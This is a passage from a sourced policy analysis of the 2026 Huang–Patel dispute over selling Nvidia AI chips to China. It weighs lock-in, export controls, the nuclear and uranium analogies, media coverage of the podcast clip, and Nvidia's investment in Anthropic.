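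Both jobs eventually ran correctly. The image model scored 57.8% on MMMU, a test that combines pictures and text, which matched or beat the reference results. Yu describes one machine and didn't run a controlled comparison with Nvidia, so the study can't establish how much work switching generally takes. It does show that switching took more work here than most small customers would want to do, but was well within the reach of a competent technical team. The work was needed even though this was the DeepSeek model best suited to Huawei's chips, and Huawei had announced full support for it more than two months earlier.

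A similar effort on older AMD chips shows how a model's design can favour particular hardware. DeepSeek stores much of V4-Flash as 4-bit numbers to save space. The older chips have to unpack these numbers while the model runs, which *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) lists among the main things that slow it down. If DeepSeek chose formats that only Huawei's chips handled well, Nvidia's chips could still run the model, but they would be slowed in a similar way.

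Both men were therefore partly right about lock-in. It affects what ordinary customers buy, but it does not prevent a large laboratory or a government from switching when it has a good reason to.

### Whether the controls helped Huawei

Huang told Patel that the controls had "accelerated their chip industry" and forced Chinese developers to concentrate on Chinese designs. Many journalists give the same account. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that Beijing has pushed harder for self-sufficiency since the first American limits in 2022, and calls this a boon for Huawei. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) reports that Beijing pressed government agencies and companies to buy Chinese chips after successive rounds of controls.

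The controls probably made some difference, since a Chinese company that keeps losing access to Nvidia's chips has an obvious reason to find a supplier that Washington can't cut off. But these accounts describe only the order of events and don't show how fast Huawei would have grown if Nvidia had kept selling. Beijing also had its own reasons to want a Chinese supplier.

When Stratechery asked Huang in March 2026 whether it surprised him that the Chinese government was now blocking Nvidia's sales, he said it didn't, because "of course, China would like to have their tech stack develop." If Beijing wants its own tech stack anyway, selling chips can delay it but probably won't prevent it. Patel's example of electric cars supports this, since China built a dominant electric car industry while Tesla was free to compete.

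China's chip shortage is another problem for Huang's account. Demand there still exceeded supply in June 2026, Rui Ma of Tech Buzz China told the Associated Press. When Huawei can sell nearly everything it makes, an extra Nvidia chip adds to China's compute without taking much business from Huawei. The two companies will compete more directly once Chinese factories catch up with demand. Nvidia's absence could matter most then, because developers who have spent years writing for Huawei's chips will have less reason to return to Nvidia.

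Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, suggested a different policy when he interviewed Huang in 2025. He thought Washington was wrong to limit sales of chips while allowing sales of the equipment that makes them, and should do the reverse because equipment is easier to track. This would make Huang's plan more likely to work, because Chinese companies could buy good American chips and would struggle to make their own. But it would also give China more computing power during the years that worry Amodei.

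### What could be true even if Amodei is right

Most of Huang's commercial claims are compatible with Amodei's fears. Developers may find it hard to leave CUDA, export controls may help Huawei, and Chinese open models may eventually lead other countries to adopt Huawei's chips, yet each shipment of H200s could still make the Chinese government more dangerous.

Huang's argument does much less to show that the sales would make America safer, because a model that runs on CUDA can still be used to attack American software.

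Dependence on American chips could give the US government some leverage, since it could threaten to cut off the supply. That leverage works only if the government is willing to impose export controls, which Huang opposed, and every threat gives Chinese customers another reason to buy from Huawei.

Huang's worry about the rest of the world is easier to separate from the question of selling chips to China. American companies can sell chips to India, the Middle East and Africa without selling them to Chinese laboratories, and they can publish open models that compete with DeepSeek's, as Nvidia already does. Huang told Stratechery that somebody had to create open models and that Nvidia had "a real capability in doing so". If those models were good enough, a buyer in Indonesia would have less reason to download a Chinese one, whichever chips its developers had used.

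## How far AI chips resemble nuclear weapons or uranium

Even if Huang is wrong about Huawei and lock-in, selling AI chips to China could still be nothing like arming North Korea. Amodei's comparison and Patel's uranium version combine three claims: that an AI chip is like a weapon, that compute is like the material inside one, and that selling either to a rival is reckless. Huang dismissed all three together. But someone can find comparing a chip to a bomb absurd and still think the sales are a terrible mistake, which is roughly what Patel argued.

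### Chips and bombs

Anyone who has a nuclear weapon and a way to deliver it can destroy a city the same day. An H200 does no harm until somebody connects it to many others, loads a model onto them and gives the model a harmful task, which most owners never do. Nuclear weapons also have no civilian use. The United States and the Soviet Union tried using nuclear explosions for jobs such as excavating land and releasing natural gas, but both gave up. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* draws the same contrast with AI itself, predicting that people will use it mostly for business and for military work such as decision support.

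The comparison with nuclear weapons fits Amodei's own policy poorly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the countries it recognises as nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", so the United States can't give one even to Britain. If AI chips belonged in the same category, Amodei would have to oppose selling them to allies too, and he doesn't. He objects to what one government could do with a very large number of chips.

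Huang was right to reject the literal comparison, though Patel had also said that compute is not a nuclear weapon. Enriched uranium is a more promising match, because most of it fuels power stations.

### How countries trade uranium

Countries routinely trade enriched uranium, under conditions that depend on how enriched it is and who is buying. Patel was therefore mistaken when he supported the uranium version of the comparison by telling Huang that "we still don't want to send enriched uranium to other countries", and later that America doesn't want to send it "anywhere".

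Uranium from a mine contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that most reactors and uranium bombs use. Enrichment plants raise that share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3% to 5%. Regulators call anything below 20% low-enriched, and bomb makers want about 90%.

Nobody can make a bomb from ordinary reactor fuel without enriching it further, but most of the work is already done. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, producing a kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units. Making the 21 kilograms of 4.5% fuel that could serve as a halfway stage takes about 133 of them:

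133 ÷ 193 ≈ 69%.

A country with a stock of fuel and some hidden centrifuges would have a large head start on building a nuclear weapon, so suppliers attach conditions even to fuel for power stations.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the basis for most of these conditions. It recognises five nuclear powers, the countries that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Members can supply them with nuclear material only under safeguards, checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A country declares what it holds, and inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and look for discrepancies. They aim to detect quickly if enough material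 for a bomb goes missing, which for highly enriched uranium means 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, now has 48 member governments. They agree on which goods to control and what to ask of buyers, including physical security and a promise not to resell without permission. The group is especially reluctant to let members sell enrichment plants.

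The United States also requires a cooperation agreement with the buyer's government before American companies can export reactors or reactor fuel. The agreement, known as a 123 agreement after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, is open to review by Congress and gives Washington a say in whether the buyer may enrich, reprocess or pass on the material.

China has one of these agreements. The United States signed it in 1985 but let it take effect only in 1998, after certifying that China was not helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons. It renewed the agreement in 2015. The American company Westinghouse supplied the designs for four reactors in China under the agreement, and the first started up in 2018. The United States has also bought fuel from Russia, its main nuclear rival, which diluted 500 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium between 1993 and 2013 and sold the result to American power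 companies.

### What the precedent supports

This history supports Huang's case more than Patel's version suggests. If compute is like enriched uranium, the usual policy would be to sell some of it, up to a limit, to buyers who accept conditions. The January 2026 rule on the H200, which sets performance limits, bars certain users and requires laboratory checks, already slightly resembles this policy.

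But the rule has no equivalent of the nuclear inspectors who visit after delivery. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress meant to stop buyers from diverting American chips to adversaries. Checking where the chips are would make chip sales more like nuclear trade, but it wouldn't show what anyone was running on them.

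In October 2018 the first Trump administration restricted nuclear exports to China because it feared that China was diverting the technology to military use. It adopted a presumption of denial for some exports, the same standard that later applied to advanced chips. Westinghouse had transferred technology to China as part of its deal, and Chinese engineers used it to develop a larger reactor of their own. Chhabra fears something similar will happen with chips.

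Suppliers also have less leverage over a chip buyer than over a country that imports reactor fuel. A power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, so a supplier that stops deliveries can eventually shut it down. An AI chip keeps working for years, so a buyer that breaks a promise about chips loses future shipments but keeps the compute it already has.

### Compute and uranium compared

The best-known proposal to regulate AI chips like uranium is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They want governments "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming each chip's recipient and would have to report later transfers. Officials would visit data centres and install tamper-evident cameras, and the destruction of obsolete chips would have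 to be verified. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that this could work because chips, like enriched uranium, are physical and very hard to make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly compares training a model to enriching uranium, because both need an input that few can produce and that governments might regulate.

The comparison holds up better on some points than on others.

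| | Nuclear weapon | Enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path to harm | Direct | Needs more enrichment and a bomb design | Need a capable model and someone to misuse it |
| Civilian uses | None | Mainly power stations | Most AI services and research |
| Can China make it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not nearly enough |
| Effect of quantity | Even one matters greatly | A bomb needs a minimum amount | Each addition helps somewhat |
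| Counting and inspection | Treaties have allowed some inspection | Inspectors weigh, sample and seal it | Easy at the factory, hard after sale |

AI Frontiers argues that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that a few suppliers can deny to everyone else. It accepts that chips come closest, but cites smuggling, better algorithms and China's ability to catch up as reasons they fall short. By contrast, it describes plutonium and enriched uranium as scarce.

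This exaggerates the difference. Uranium ore is fairly common, and the hard part is enriching it. Similarly, silicon is everywhere, but only a few factories can turn it into an H200. Chip factories are harder to hide than enrichment plants, which both Iran and North Korea have built in secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that a covert factory can't currently make the most advanced AI chips because it would need to be too large and complex to hide. China has no need to hide its factories. It can't yet make enough good chips, though that will change.

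Chips are also easy to count at first. *How to Catch a GPU* describes how inspectors could follow each one from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, since TSMC dominates the packaging stage. But millions of chips have already left the factory, and *The Closing Window* (2026) says tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips that companies have already sold. For example, the top of Epoch AI's range for the compute smuggled into China is more than five times the bottom, and that much uncertainty about missing uranium would count as failure for an IAEA inspector.

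*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Sastry and colleagues recommend controlling compute but note two ways it differs from uranium: chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it. The second difference matters more for Amodei's argument, because a ban on chips can slow China's training but can't keep out a model that an American company publishes or a thief steals. China would still need chips to run the model on a large scale.

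### Thresholds and purposes

Hendrycks and colleagues also write that the amount of compute largely determines what an AI can do, just as the amount of nuclear material influences the size of an explosion. They cite a correlation of more than 95% between compute and scores on standard tests. The claim is weaker for uranium, because a bomb needs a minimum amount to explode at all, and beyond that its design matters a great deal. AI has no known equivalent of that minimum.

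An AI Frontiers essay makes a related argument about power. Even one crude bomb changes a country's position, whereas somewhat better AI makes an army only somewhat stronger. The essay allows one exception, which is that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. That is very close to Amodei's fear about a country of geniuses in a datacenter. The nuclear comparison therefore fits best if Amodei's forecast is right, so it can't be used as evidence for that forecast.

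Huang rejected the comparison, but he treated compute like uranium when he argued from a threshold, as if China already had enough for a bomb. Patel replied that every extra chip helps, which isn't how uranium works in a bomb. Patel's account of compute is better, but it weakens his own analogy.

A bigger problem for the analogy is that nobody can tell what a chip will be used for from how powerful it is, whereas uranium's enrichment level is a good guide to its use. A power station runs well on 4.5% enriched fuel, so its owner has little reason to ask for 90%, and suppliers can refuse to sell bomb-grade material without harming the electricity business. But the most powerful chips are the best ones for attacking software, running a chatbot and designing a medicine, so limiting their speed makes them less useful to every customer, including the harmless ones.

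*The LLM Mirage* (2026) accepts that a shortage of compute can hold back the most advanced research, but criticises American policy for also using compute to measure how easily someone could turn AI into a weapon. Officials like compute limits partly because they can write them as numbers and check them against shipments, which doesn't make the numbers a good guide to danger. This is a fair criticism of the threshold, but Amodei's case rests more on total national capability, for which the amount of compute is a much better guide.

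Chemicals may offer a closer comparison than bombs or uranium because, as with AI chips, most buyers are ordinary businesses. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is an ingredient in some inks and dyes, and also in mustard gas. Governments let companies trade it but require declarations and inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws on both the nuclear rules and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which controls such ingredients. It warns that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has large gaps, while AI is advancing much faster.

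### Whether selling to a rival is reckless

Amodei's use of North Korea as the buyer in his comparison makes the question of selling chips to China seem easier than it is. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device three years later. It does almost no trade with the United States, which loses nothing by refusing to sell it weapons. China is a recognised nuclear power that joined the treaty in 1992 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. It traded about $580 billion of goods with the United States in 2024. China can also retaliate because it refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, as *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) points out.

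None of this makes it safe to sell AI chips to China. But Amodei's comparison includes the danger of selling them and leaves out the downsides of refusing to sell them, which are a large part of what he and Huang disagree about.

The danger also differs. Selling a warhead to a country that has none would create a new nuclear power. China already has hundreds of warheads, so one more would change little. Amodei fears that AI could upset the balance between existing powers.

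Hendrycks and colleagues treat these two problems separately. Their uranium-style controls are mainly meant for "rogue actors", which they define as terrorist groups and small pariah states, a description that fits North Korea. They expect deterrence to restrain a rival such as China. They predict that each superpower will threaten to sabotage any AI project that might let the other dominate it. The threatened sabotage ranges from hidden cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

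The paper therefore only partly supports Amodei's position. It favors treating chips like uranium, and in one of its smuggling examples the chips end up in China. But it says that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", and it warns that a bid for a monopoly would invite attacks. Amodei wants China to be at a disadvantage when the important negotiations begin. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about how rivals behave, the controls could make that period more dangerous, even if they slow China down.

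Nuclear history is another reason to doubt that negotiating from a lead will work. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear work. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that China might see similar proposals for AI the same way. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other.

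A single case can't show that China would refuse a deal, and Amodei could answer that the Baruch Plan offered the Soviet Union too little. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, which Hatz also reviews, proposes a deal meant to offer more. Member countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and together deny chips to countries that didn't join. This resembles Amodei's idea of selling the cures but not the data centres, except that a country could qualify for the chips by joining.

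Hatz thinks the nuclear comparison is worth keeping despite the differences, because it offers ideas about deterrence, examples of what to avoid and evidence that governments have seriously considered very ambitious agreements. She even thinks it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good defence of the research, but it gives little support to Amodei's comparison, in which he takes one feature of nuclear weapons (nobody should sell them to an enemy) and leaves the listener to assume that chips share it.

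The case against the sales doesn't depend on the comparison. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which is sceptical of the controls, summarises the best version of Patel's argument without any nuclear language: Chinese AI could be decisive in a war, and America should use its advantage in chips while it has one. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) took the opposite side. It argued that the danger of the sales depends on how soon superintelligence will arrive, and that progress had plateaued. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The reasoning is still useful, but the evidence is out of date, and the same reasoning now points more towards caution.

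Beijing's behaviour is harder to fit into the comparison. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that in January Chinese customs officials told their agents that the H200 was "not permitted" to enter the country, even though Washington had issued export licences. A country seeking nuclear weapons would be unlikely to refuse a warhead. Graylin and Rosenwasser take the refusal of the H200 as the clearest sign that China isn't in an all-out race to build human-level AI. It could also mean that Beijing would rather have a strong chip industry in five years than more compute now, which is what Amodei and Chhabra would expect. Either way, the Chinese government evidently doesn't regard each H200 as a decisive weapon.

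### The objection about electricity

Huang had objected that Patel's reasoning would cover electricity too. The nuclear rules already deal with this problem. A bomb programme needs electricity, steel and pumps, but nobody tries to ban trade in all three. The Nuclear Suppliers Group leaves electricity and ordinary steel uncontrolled and controls particular items that are especially useful for nuclear work. These include certain frequency changers, which supply power at the high, steady frequencies that centrifuge motors need, and some grades of maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in centrifuges.

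The same approach works reasonably well for AI. Patel's logic doesn't extend to electricity, because China generates more of it than the United States does and doesn't buy it from American companies, so Washington has nothing to withhold. Ordinary processors add little to a large training run and China can get them from many suppliers, while advanced AI chips add a lot and are made by only a few companies.

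Huang's objection does show why limits on AI chip sales are burdensome. A ban on AI chips affects hospitals, universities and software companies, whereas a ban on special steel inconveniences a few specialised manufacturers. The limits will also need constant revision, because a chip that only a few laboratories could use in 2022 may be ordinary equipment by 2030.

Huang could have made a different argument about electricity. Graylin and Rosenwasser call AI a general-purpose technology like electricity, and they expect countries to gain most by using it widely and safely. They also write that a commercial AI model "is not enriched uranium", because people come to depend on it and will look elsewhere if Washington cuts them off. They were criticising a short-lived American order that restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, so the remark doesn't settle the question about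 chips. Chips have to be manufactured and shipped, unlike models, which are software that people can copy.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI resembles electricity in how widely people will use it, but they object that the comparison leaves out the threat to national security. The Mythos episode supports their objection. AI can be as useful as electricity and also find ways into another country's computers.

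### Huang's own nuclear comparison

Three months after the podcast, a news article attributed a nuclear comparison to Huang himself. *Jensen Huang says sovereign AI development tops nuclear weapons* (Ho, 2026) covers the market for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country builds and controls for itself. In the Chinese edition's headline, Huang calls sovereign AI more important than developing the atomic bomb. Both headlines paraphrase him, so they are weak evidence of his exact words.

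Even if the paraphrase is accurate, Huang could still think Amodei's comparison absurd, because he was ranking the two technologies by importance, not danger. A government could easily gain more from data centres than from warheads, especially if it never intended to use the warheads.

The remark is hard to reconcile with Huang's case to Washington that supplying China, a rival, is ordinary business. If having its own AI matters more to a country than having nuclear weapons, it must also matter a great deal which countries have it. Yet in April, Huang had treated China's access to compute mainly as a question of market share.

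His other statements that year were closer to his position in April. According to the Chinese translation by 林 (2026), in *黄仁勋：未来的世界必然是开源与闭源模型并存*, he told Axios in July that governments should regulate uses of AI, such as medicine and self-driving cars, and let the underlying technology spread as fast as possible. He called the raw technology dual-use, the property Patel had in mind when he compared compute to uranium. Regulating uses makes sense inside one country, but American regulators can't inspect a Chinese military laboratory, so their best chance to influence what happens there is before the chips are exported.

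In September, Huang compared AI infrastructure with water, roads, electricity and the internet during a public conversation with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. "Every single country needs to build infrastructure", he said (IANS, *Countries must build their own AI capacity*, 2026). By October he was travelling around Europe with what Basu, in *I am giving you money!* (2026), calls a multibillion-dollar chequebook, encouraging governments to build AI infrastructure.

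Huang presumably didn't mean "every single country" to include North Korea. If he didn't, he agrees with Amodei that some governments shouldn't have these chips, and they disagree about whether China's is one of them.

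## How the clip spread and how people responded, April 2026

Patel released the 103-minute interview on Wednesday 15 April. He and Huang spent most of it discussing Nvidia's business, including its suppliers, its competitors and how it allocates scarce chips. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the whole conversation but notes that everyone online was talking about the part on China. That part lasts 37 minutes, and Patel's promotional clip lasts about two.

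Interviewers had rarely pressed Huang on chip sales to China before. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* counts more than fifteen podcasts of an hour or longer that he had done since the export controls began in October 2022, and finds that almost none seriously raised chips or China. John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary who runs CSIS, didn't ask him a direct question about the controls. The television host Fareed Zakaria did ask about China, and Huang replied that its military didn't need Nvidia's chips. ChinaTalk objects that researchers can find the Chinese army's purchase orders for Nvidia hardware with a web search.

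### The clip and the transcript

Patel released the clip on the day of the interview under the title "Jensen Huang Fires Back on China Chip Ban". Ray Data Co, a company that keeps notes on podcasts, outlined it in *Jensen Huang Fires Back on China Chip Ban* (2026). According to the outline, the clip opens with Patel's line about Boeing and North Korea, continues through the "lunacy" remark, the uranium version of the comparison, Tesla and the iPhone, and ends with Huang's complaint about a "losing mindset". The interview transcript has nearly 700 words between those two points, too many for a two-minute clip, so Patel or his editors probably cut some of it.

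The clip leaves out that Patel had said he was playing devil's advocate, that the argument had started with Claude Mythos Preview, and that Huang had said nobody was advocating "all or nothing". It stops just before Patel offers to change the subject and Huang tells him not to, because he is enjoying it. The clip also omits Huang's concessions that a Chinese Mythos would be "not good" and that Nvidia's sales would of course send China compute, and those admissions hurt his case more than anything in the clip.

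Two days later Patel's channel followed the clip of the quarrel with a second, about three minutes long, in which Huang makes his case for the sales. Ray Data Co's *Jensen Huang Makes the Case for Selling Chips to China* (2026) summarizes the second clip as covering the fear that DeepSeek would come out on Huawei first, Huawei's record year, and the decline of the American telecoms industry. These remarks are far apart in the transcript, so an editor must have joined them.

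### From the clip to the headlines

The press made two separate stories out of the exchange, one about nuclear weapons and one about Huang's temper.

Descriptions of Huang's temper got stronger as outlets repeated them. On 16 April an X account called The AI Investor posted that Huang had "nearly lost his composure" despite showing "tremendous patience". Tom's Hardware used the first phrase in its headline, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang ‘nearly lost his composure’ when pressed*, and left out the second. Wilkins (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Loses His Cool at Tough Question*, credited Tom's Hardware but dropped "nearly" and wrote that Huang "blew his stack". Neither article mentions North Korea or uranium. Tom's Hardware did quote Huang at length on the American tech stack and the five layers of AI, so it presented much more of his argument than its headline suggested.

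In the transcript, Huang calls Patel's arguments "childish" and tells him at the end that he enjoyed the interview. A transcript can't show how angry Huang sounded.

Outlets that covered the insults often misidentified what Huang was insulting. NDTV merged his replies to two analogies. Hong, a reporter for the Korean outlet Digital Today, relayed a Business Insider story about the clash with Amodei. Malik (2026) summarised the whole interview for investors in *Michael Burry Says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang ‘Squirmed And Obfuscated’*.

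| Source | What it reported | What the transcript shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Data Co | Huang called comparing AI to enriched uranium "lunacy", and the uranium analogy was Amodei's | "Lunacy" was his reply to the line about Boeing and North Korea, and the uranium analogy was Patel's |
| Hong | Huang directly criticised Amodei's remarks as "madness" | Huang said "lunacy", in reply to Patel's paraphrase, and didn't name Amodei |
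| Malik | Huang argued that refusing to sell would lead to a "loser mindset" | Huang said "losing mindset" about the premise that Nvidia would lose China anyway |

Hong's version is the least misleading, since Patel had just named Amodei and "madness" means much the same as "lunacy". Ray Data Co's mistake is worse because it replaces Amodei's comparison with a milder one that he didn't make.

### Huang's manner and Patel's

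In *Jensen's Puzzling Logic*, Kantrowitz (2026) called the interview a "Rorschach test" for the technology industry. Some saw Huang bravely defending his company against a needlessly hostile interviewer, while others saw him lose his composure over ordinary, well-informed questions. Kantrowitz, who had interviewed an emotional Amodei the summer before, thought the truth was somewhere in between. But he wrote that Huang had evaded the question about cyberwarfare "time and again", and the transcript supports this.

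Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, wrote that Huang "squirmed and obfuscated" and that Patel had "nailed it". Burry had been betting against Nvidia's shares since November, so he stood to gain if other investors agreed. Investors mostly didn't react, and according to Malik, the shares fell 0.3% that Thursday after rising for eleven straight days.

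Others thought money explained Huang's answers. Miessler (2026), in *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips*, accepted Huang's point about keeping a rival country reliant on American technology. But Miessler thought Huang was far too dismissive of the immediate danger, and cited the saying that it is hard to make someone understand something when their pay depends on not understanding it. Mowshowitz, who owns Nvidia shares, went further and suggested that Huang understood Patel and was pretending not to. Nobody outside Nvidia can check that, and it wouldn't affect the argument about China's compute.

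Listeners criticised Patel too, though more gently. On the Dwarkesh Podcast website, one complained that the conversation went in circles and suggested a Socratic approach, in which Patel would restate Huang's position, for example that sales wouldn't speed up Chinese AI at all, and let him correct it. The listener expected that Huang would then have to admit that sales would speed it up. Patel did try something like this when he asked Huang to acknowledge a potential downside, but a more patient interviewer might have repeated the question when Huang didn't answer.

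Some listeners found Huang patronising. Another listener guessed that Huang argues like this with his own employees and thought Patel should take it as a compliment.

### Criticism of Huang's arguments

Huang had told Patel that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips. Alec Stapp, co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, called this misleading in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. Compute depends on how much arithmetic the chips can do, and a country can make billions of chips for cars and washing machines without being able to train a large model.

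The economics writer Noah Smith asked why anyone would pay Nvidia's prices if a developer could do just as well by connecting lots of older chips. His *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* (2026) puts Nvidia's profits at up to $120 billion a year, mostly from AI chips. Huang had given part of an answer when he told Patel that American data centres are short of electricity and will pay for chips that use less of it. That doesn't explain why Chinese companies, which have plenty of power, want them as well. Smith thought the case for the controls was at least coherent, though not certain, since it rests on many assumptions.

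Mowshowitz made two objections that Patel hadn't. The first was that Nvidia could already sell every chip it made, so each chip sold to China meant one fewer for American customers. The January rule on the H200 is meant to prevent this by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders. Huang had told Patel that suppliers could clear any bottleneck within two or three years. If he is right, the objection will eventually stop applying, but not during the years that Amodei considers critical.

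Mowshowitz's second objection was that China wants its own chip industry, so it will restrict Nvidia whenever Nvidia's sales threaten Huawei's. Nvidia could then sell chips to China only when they did nothing to slow Huawei down. As he puts it, "you only get to make sales that are a mistake." This is more damaging than the objections about Huang's motives, because it accepts his goal of keeping China on American technology and gives a reason why selling chips can't achieve it. The Chinese customs officials who turned away the H200 in January were already behaving roughly as Mowshowitz predicts.

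Critics were harshest about Huang's proposal to deal with AI hacking through dialogue. ChinaTalk called it "willfully naïve" and said an earlier truce on hacking between Barack Obama and Xi had lasted perhaps three months. Chinese hackers have since broken into American power grids, water utilities and ports. Mowshowitz supports talks with China but doubts that anyone could verify a promise not to use a capability. He added that even if the Chinese government kept its word, North Korean hackers could download the models that Chinese companies publish.

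That last point is also a problem for Patel, because export controls can delay a Chinese model but can't stop it from spreading once it's published. ChinaTalk preferred Patel's arguments overall but thought people were too excited about hacking. It expected armies to respond to a model like Mythos with isolated networks and hardwired communications, and any advantage from new software to be brief. It also thought controls on chipmaking tools mattered at least as much as chip sales, and complained that the Trump administration had done almost nothing to tighten them.

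Mowshowitz also pointed out that Huang had dismissed the nuclear and uranium comparisons without giving an argument. Huang later gave one in a talk that Tom's Hardware covered, saying it made no sense to compare Nvidia's GPUs to atomic bombs because a billion people have the GPUs and he recommends them to his own children. This is an argument against a literal reading of Amodei's comparison, but Amodei's concern had little to do with consumer graphics cards.

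### The case for Huang

Huang had fewer defenders, and some of them made arguments he hadn't. Kantrowitz thought the strongest case against the controls was that spreading Nvidia's technology makes AI models more likely to carry American values. He suspected that Huang couldn't say so for fear of offending Beijing. It isn't clear how this would work, since a Chinese company can use any chip to train a model that follows the Communist Party's line.

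One of Mowshowitz's readers proposed another unspoken reason: as long as China can buy Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, it has less to gain from a war that would wreck the factories there. There is no evidence that Huang had this in mind. The argument also depends on Beijing wanting the chips badly, which its treatment of the H200 makes doubtful.

The X user teortaxes, whom ChinaTalk quotes at length, defended Huang's judgement more than his reasoning. Huang rose from cleaning toilets to running one of the most important companies in the world, and teortaxes thinks his instinct for which moves are self-defeating matters more than consistency in debate. That record is a fair reason to listen to Huang about the chip business but a weaker one to trust him about national security, where a move can be good for Nvidia and bad for the country.

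A listener commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast website agreed with Huang that America shouldn't give up the open-source market. The comments also include the argument that Patel's position makes sense only if the next few years are critical, and that Huang is right if the contest will last for decades.

Sriram Krishnan, whom Trump had appointed as a White House adviser on AI, made the same observation about everyone. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that people's reactions followed directly from whether they expected the leading labs to build human-level AI soon, and he asked to hear from anyone who didn't fit the pattern.

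ChinaTalk seems to be one exception to Krishnan's rule, since it sided with Patel but expected wars to depend on large quantities of physical weapons for a long time. Mowshowitz expects superintelligence, but he argued that one could reject Huang's case without expecting it, because compute already matters to a country's economy and security. The rule probably still explains much of the disagreement.

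Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, also thought Huang had mostly failed, but was sorry that he had. He wrote that young AI policy researchers can hardly get taken seriously unless they support export controls, and called this a "monoculture". If he is right, the one-sided reaction to the interview partly reflects who writes long commentaries on AI podcasts. It would also mean that people put too little work into the best arguments against the controls, which might be one reason Huang's were so easy to attack.

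None of these reports quotes a response from Amodei or Anthropic, or anything from Nvidia beyond Huang's own words. No Chinese official or state newspaper appears to have responded to the clip in April either. Krishnan's post came closest to an official American response, but he didn't say whether he agreed with Huang or Amodei.

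## Nvidia's investment in Anthropic, November 2025 to December 2026

Nvidia and Anthropic had been partners for almost five months when Huang called Amodei's comparison lunacy. On 18 November 2025, they announced a deal with Microsoft. Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which would run Claude on Nvidia hardware (Anthropic, 2025).

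Anthropic also committed to using Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, initially up to one gigawatt. That was a little under a tenth of the power Epoch AI estimated for all the world's AI chips. Engineers from the two companies would tune Claude to run faster and more cheaply on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia would design future chips with Anthropic's needs in mind.

The deal came less than four months after the quarrel of summer 2025, and both sides kept arguing afterward. Two weeks after the deal, Chhabra asked the Senate to keep H200-class chips out of China. Seven weeks after that, in Davos, Amodei compared selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

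### How much Nvidia paid

Nvidia's promise to invest "up to" $10 billion set no minimum. Nvidia could pay less, pay in stages or, if the deal's conditions were not met, pay nothing. Nvidia described the agreement as "subject to certain closing conditions" in its filing for the quarter that ended in October 2025, which the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) quotes in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*.

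Nvidia's later filings don't show what became of the promise. In August 2026 Nvidia (2026) told investors that it had $99 billion of equity investments and had committed another $25 billion, "subject to certain contingencies", to AI developers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies. It gave no separate figure for Anthropic. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found that Nvidia had not named Anthropic in any filing since November 2025.

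In September 2026, Reuters reported that Nvidia was considering investing up to $10 billion in Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) as an anchor investor, one that commits to buying shares before the company markets them widely. Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion, according to the story, which The Straits Times published as *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic’s mega IPO, sources say* (2026).

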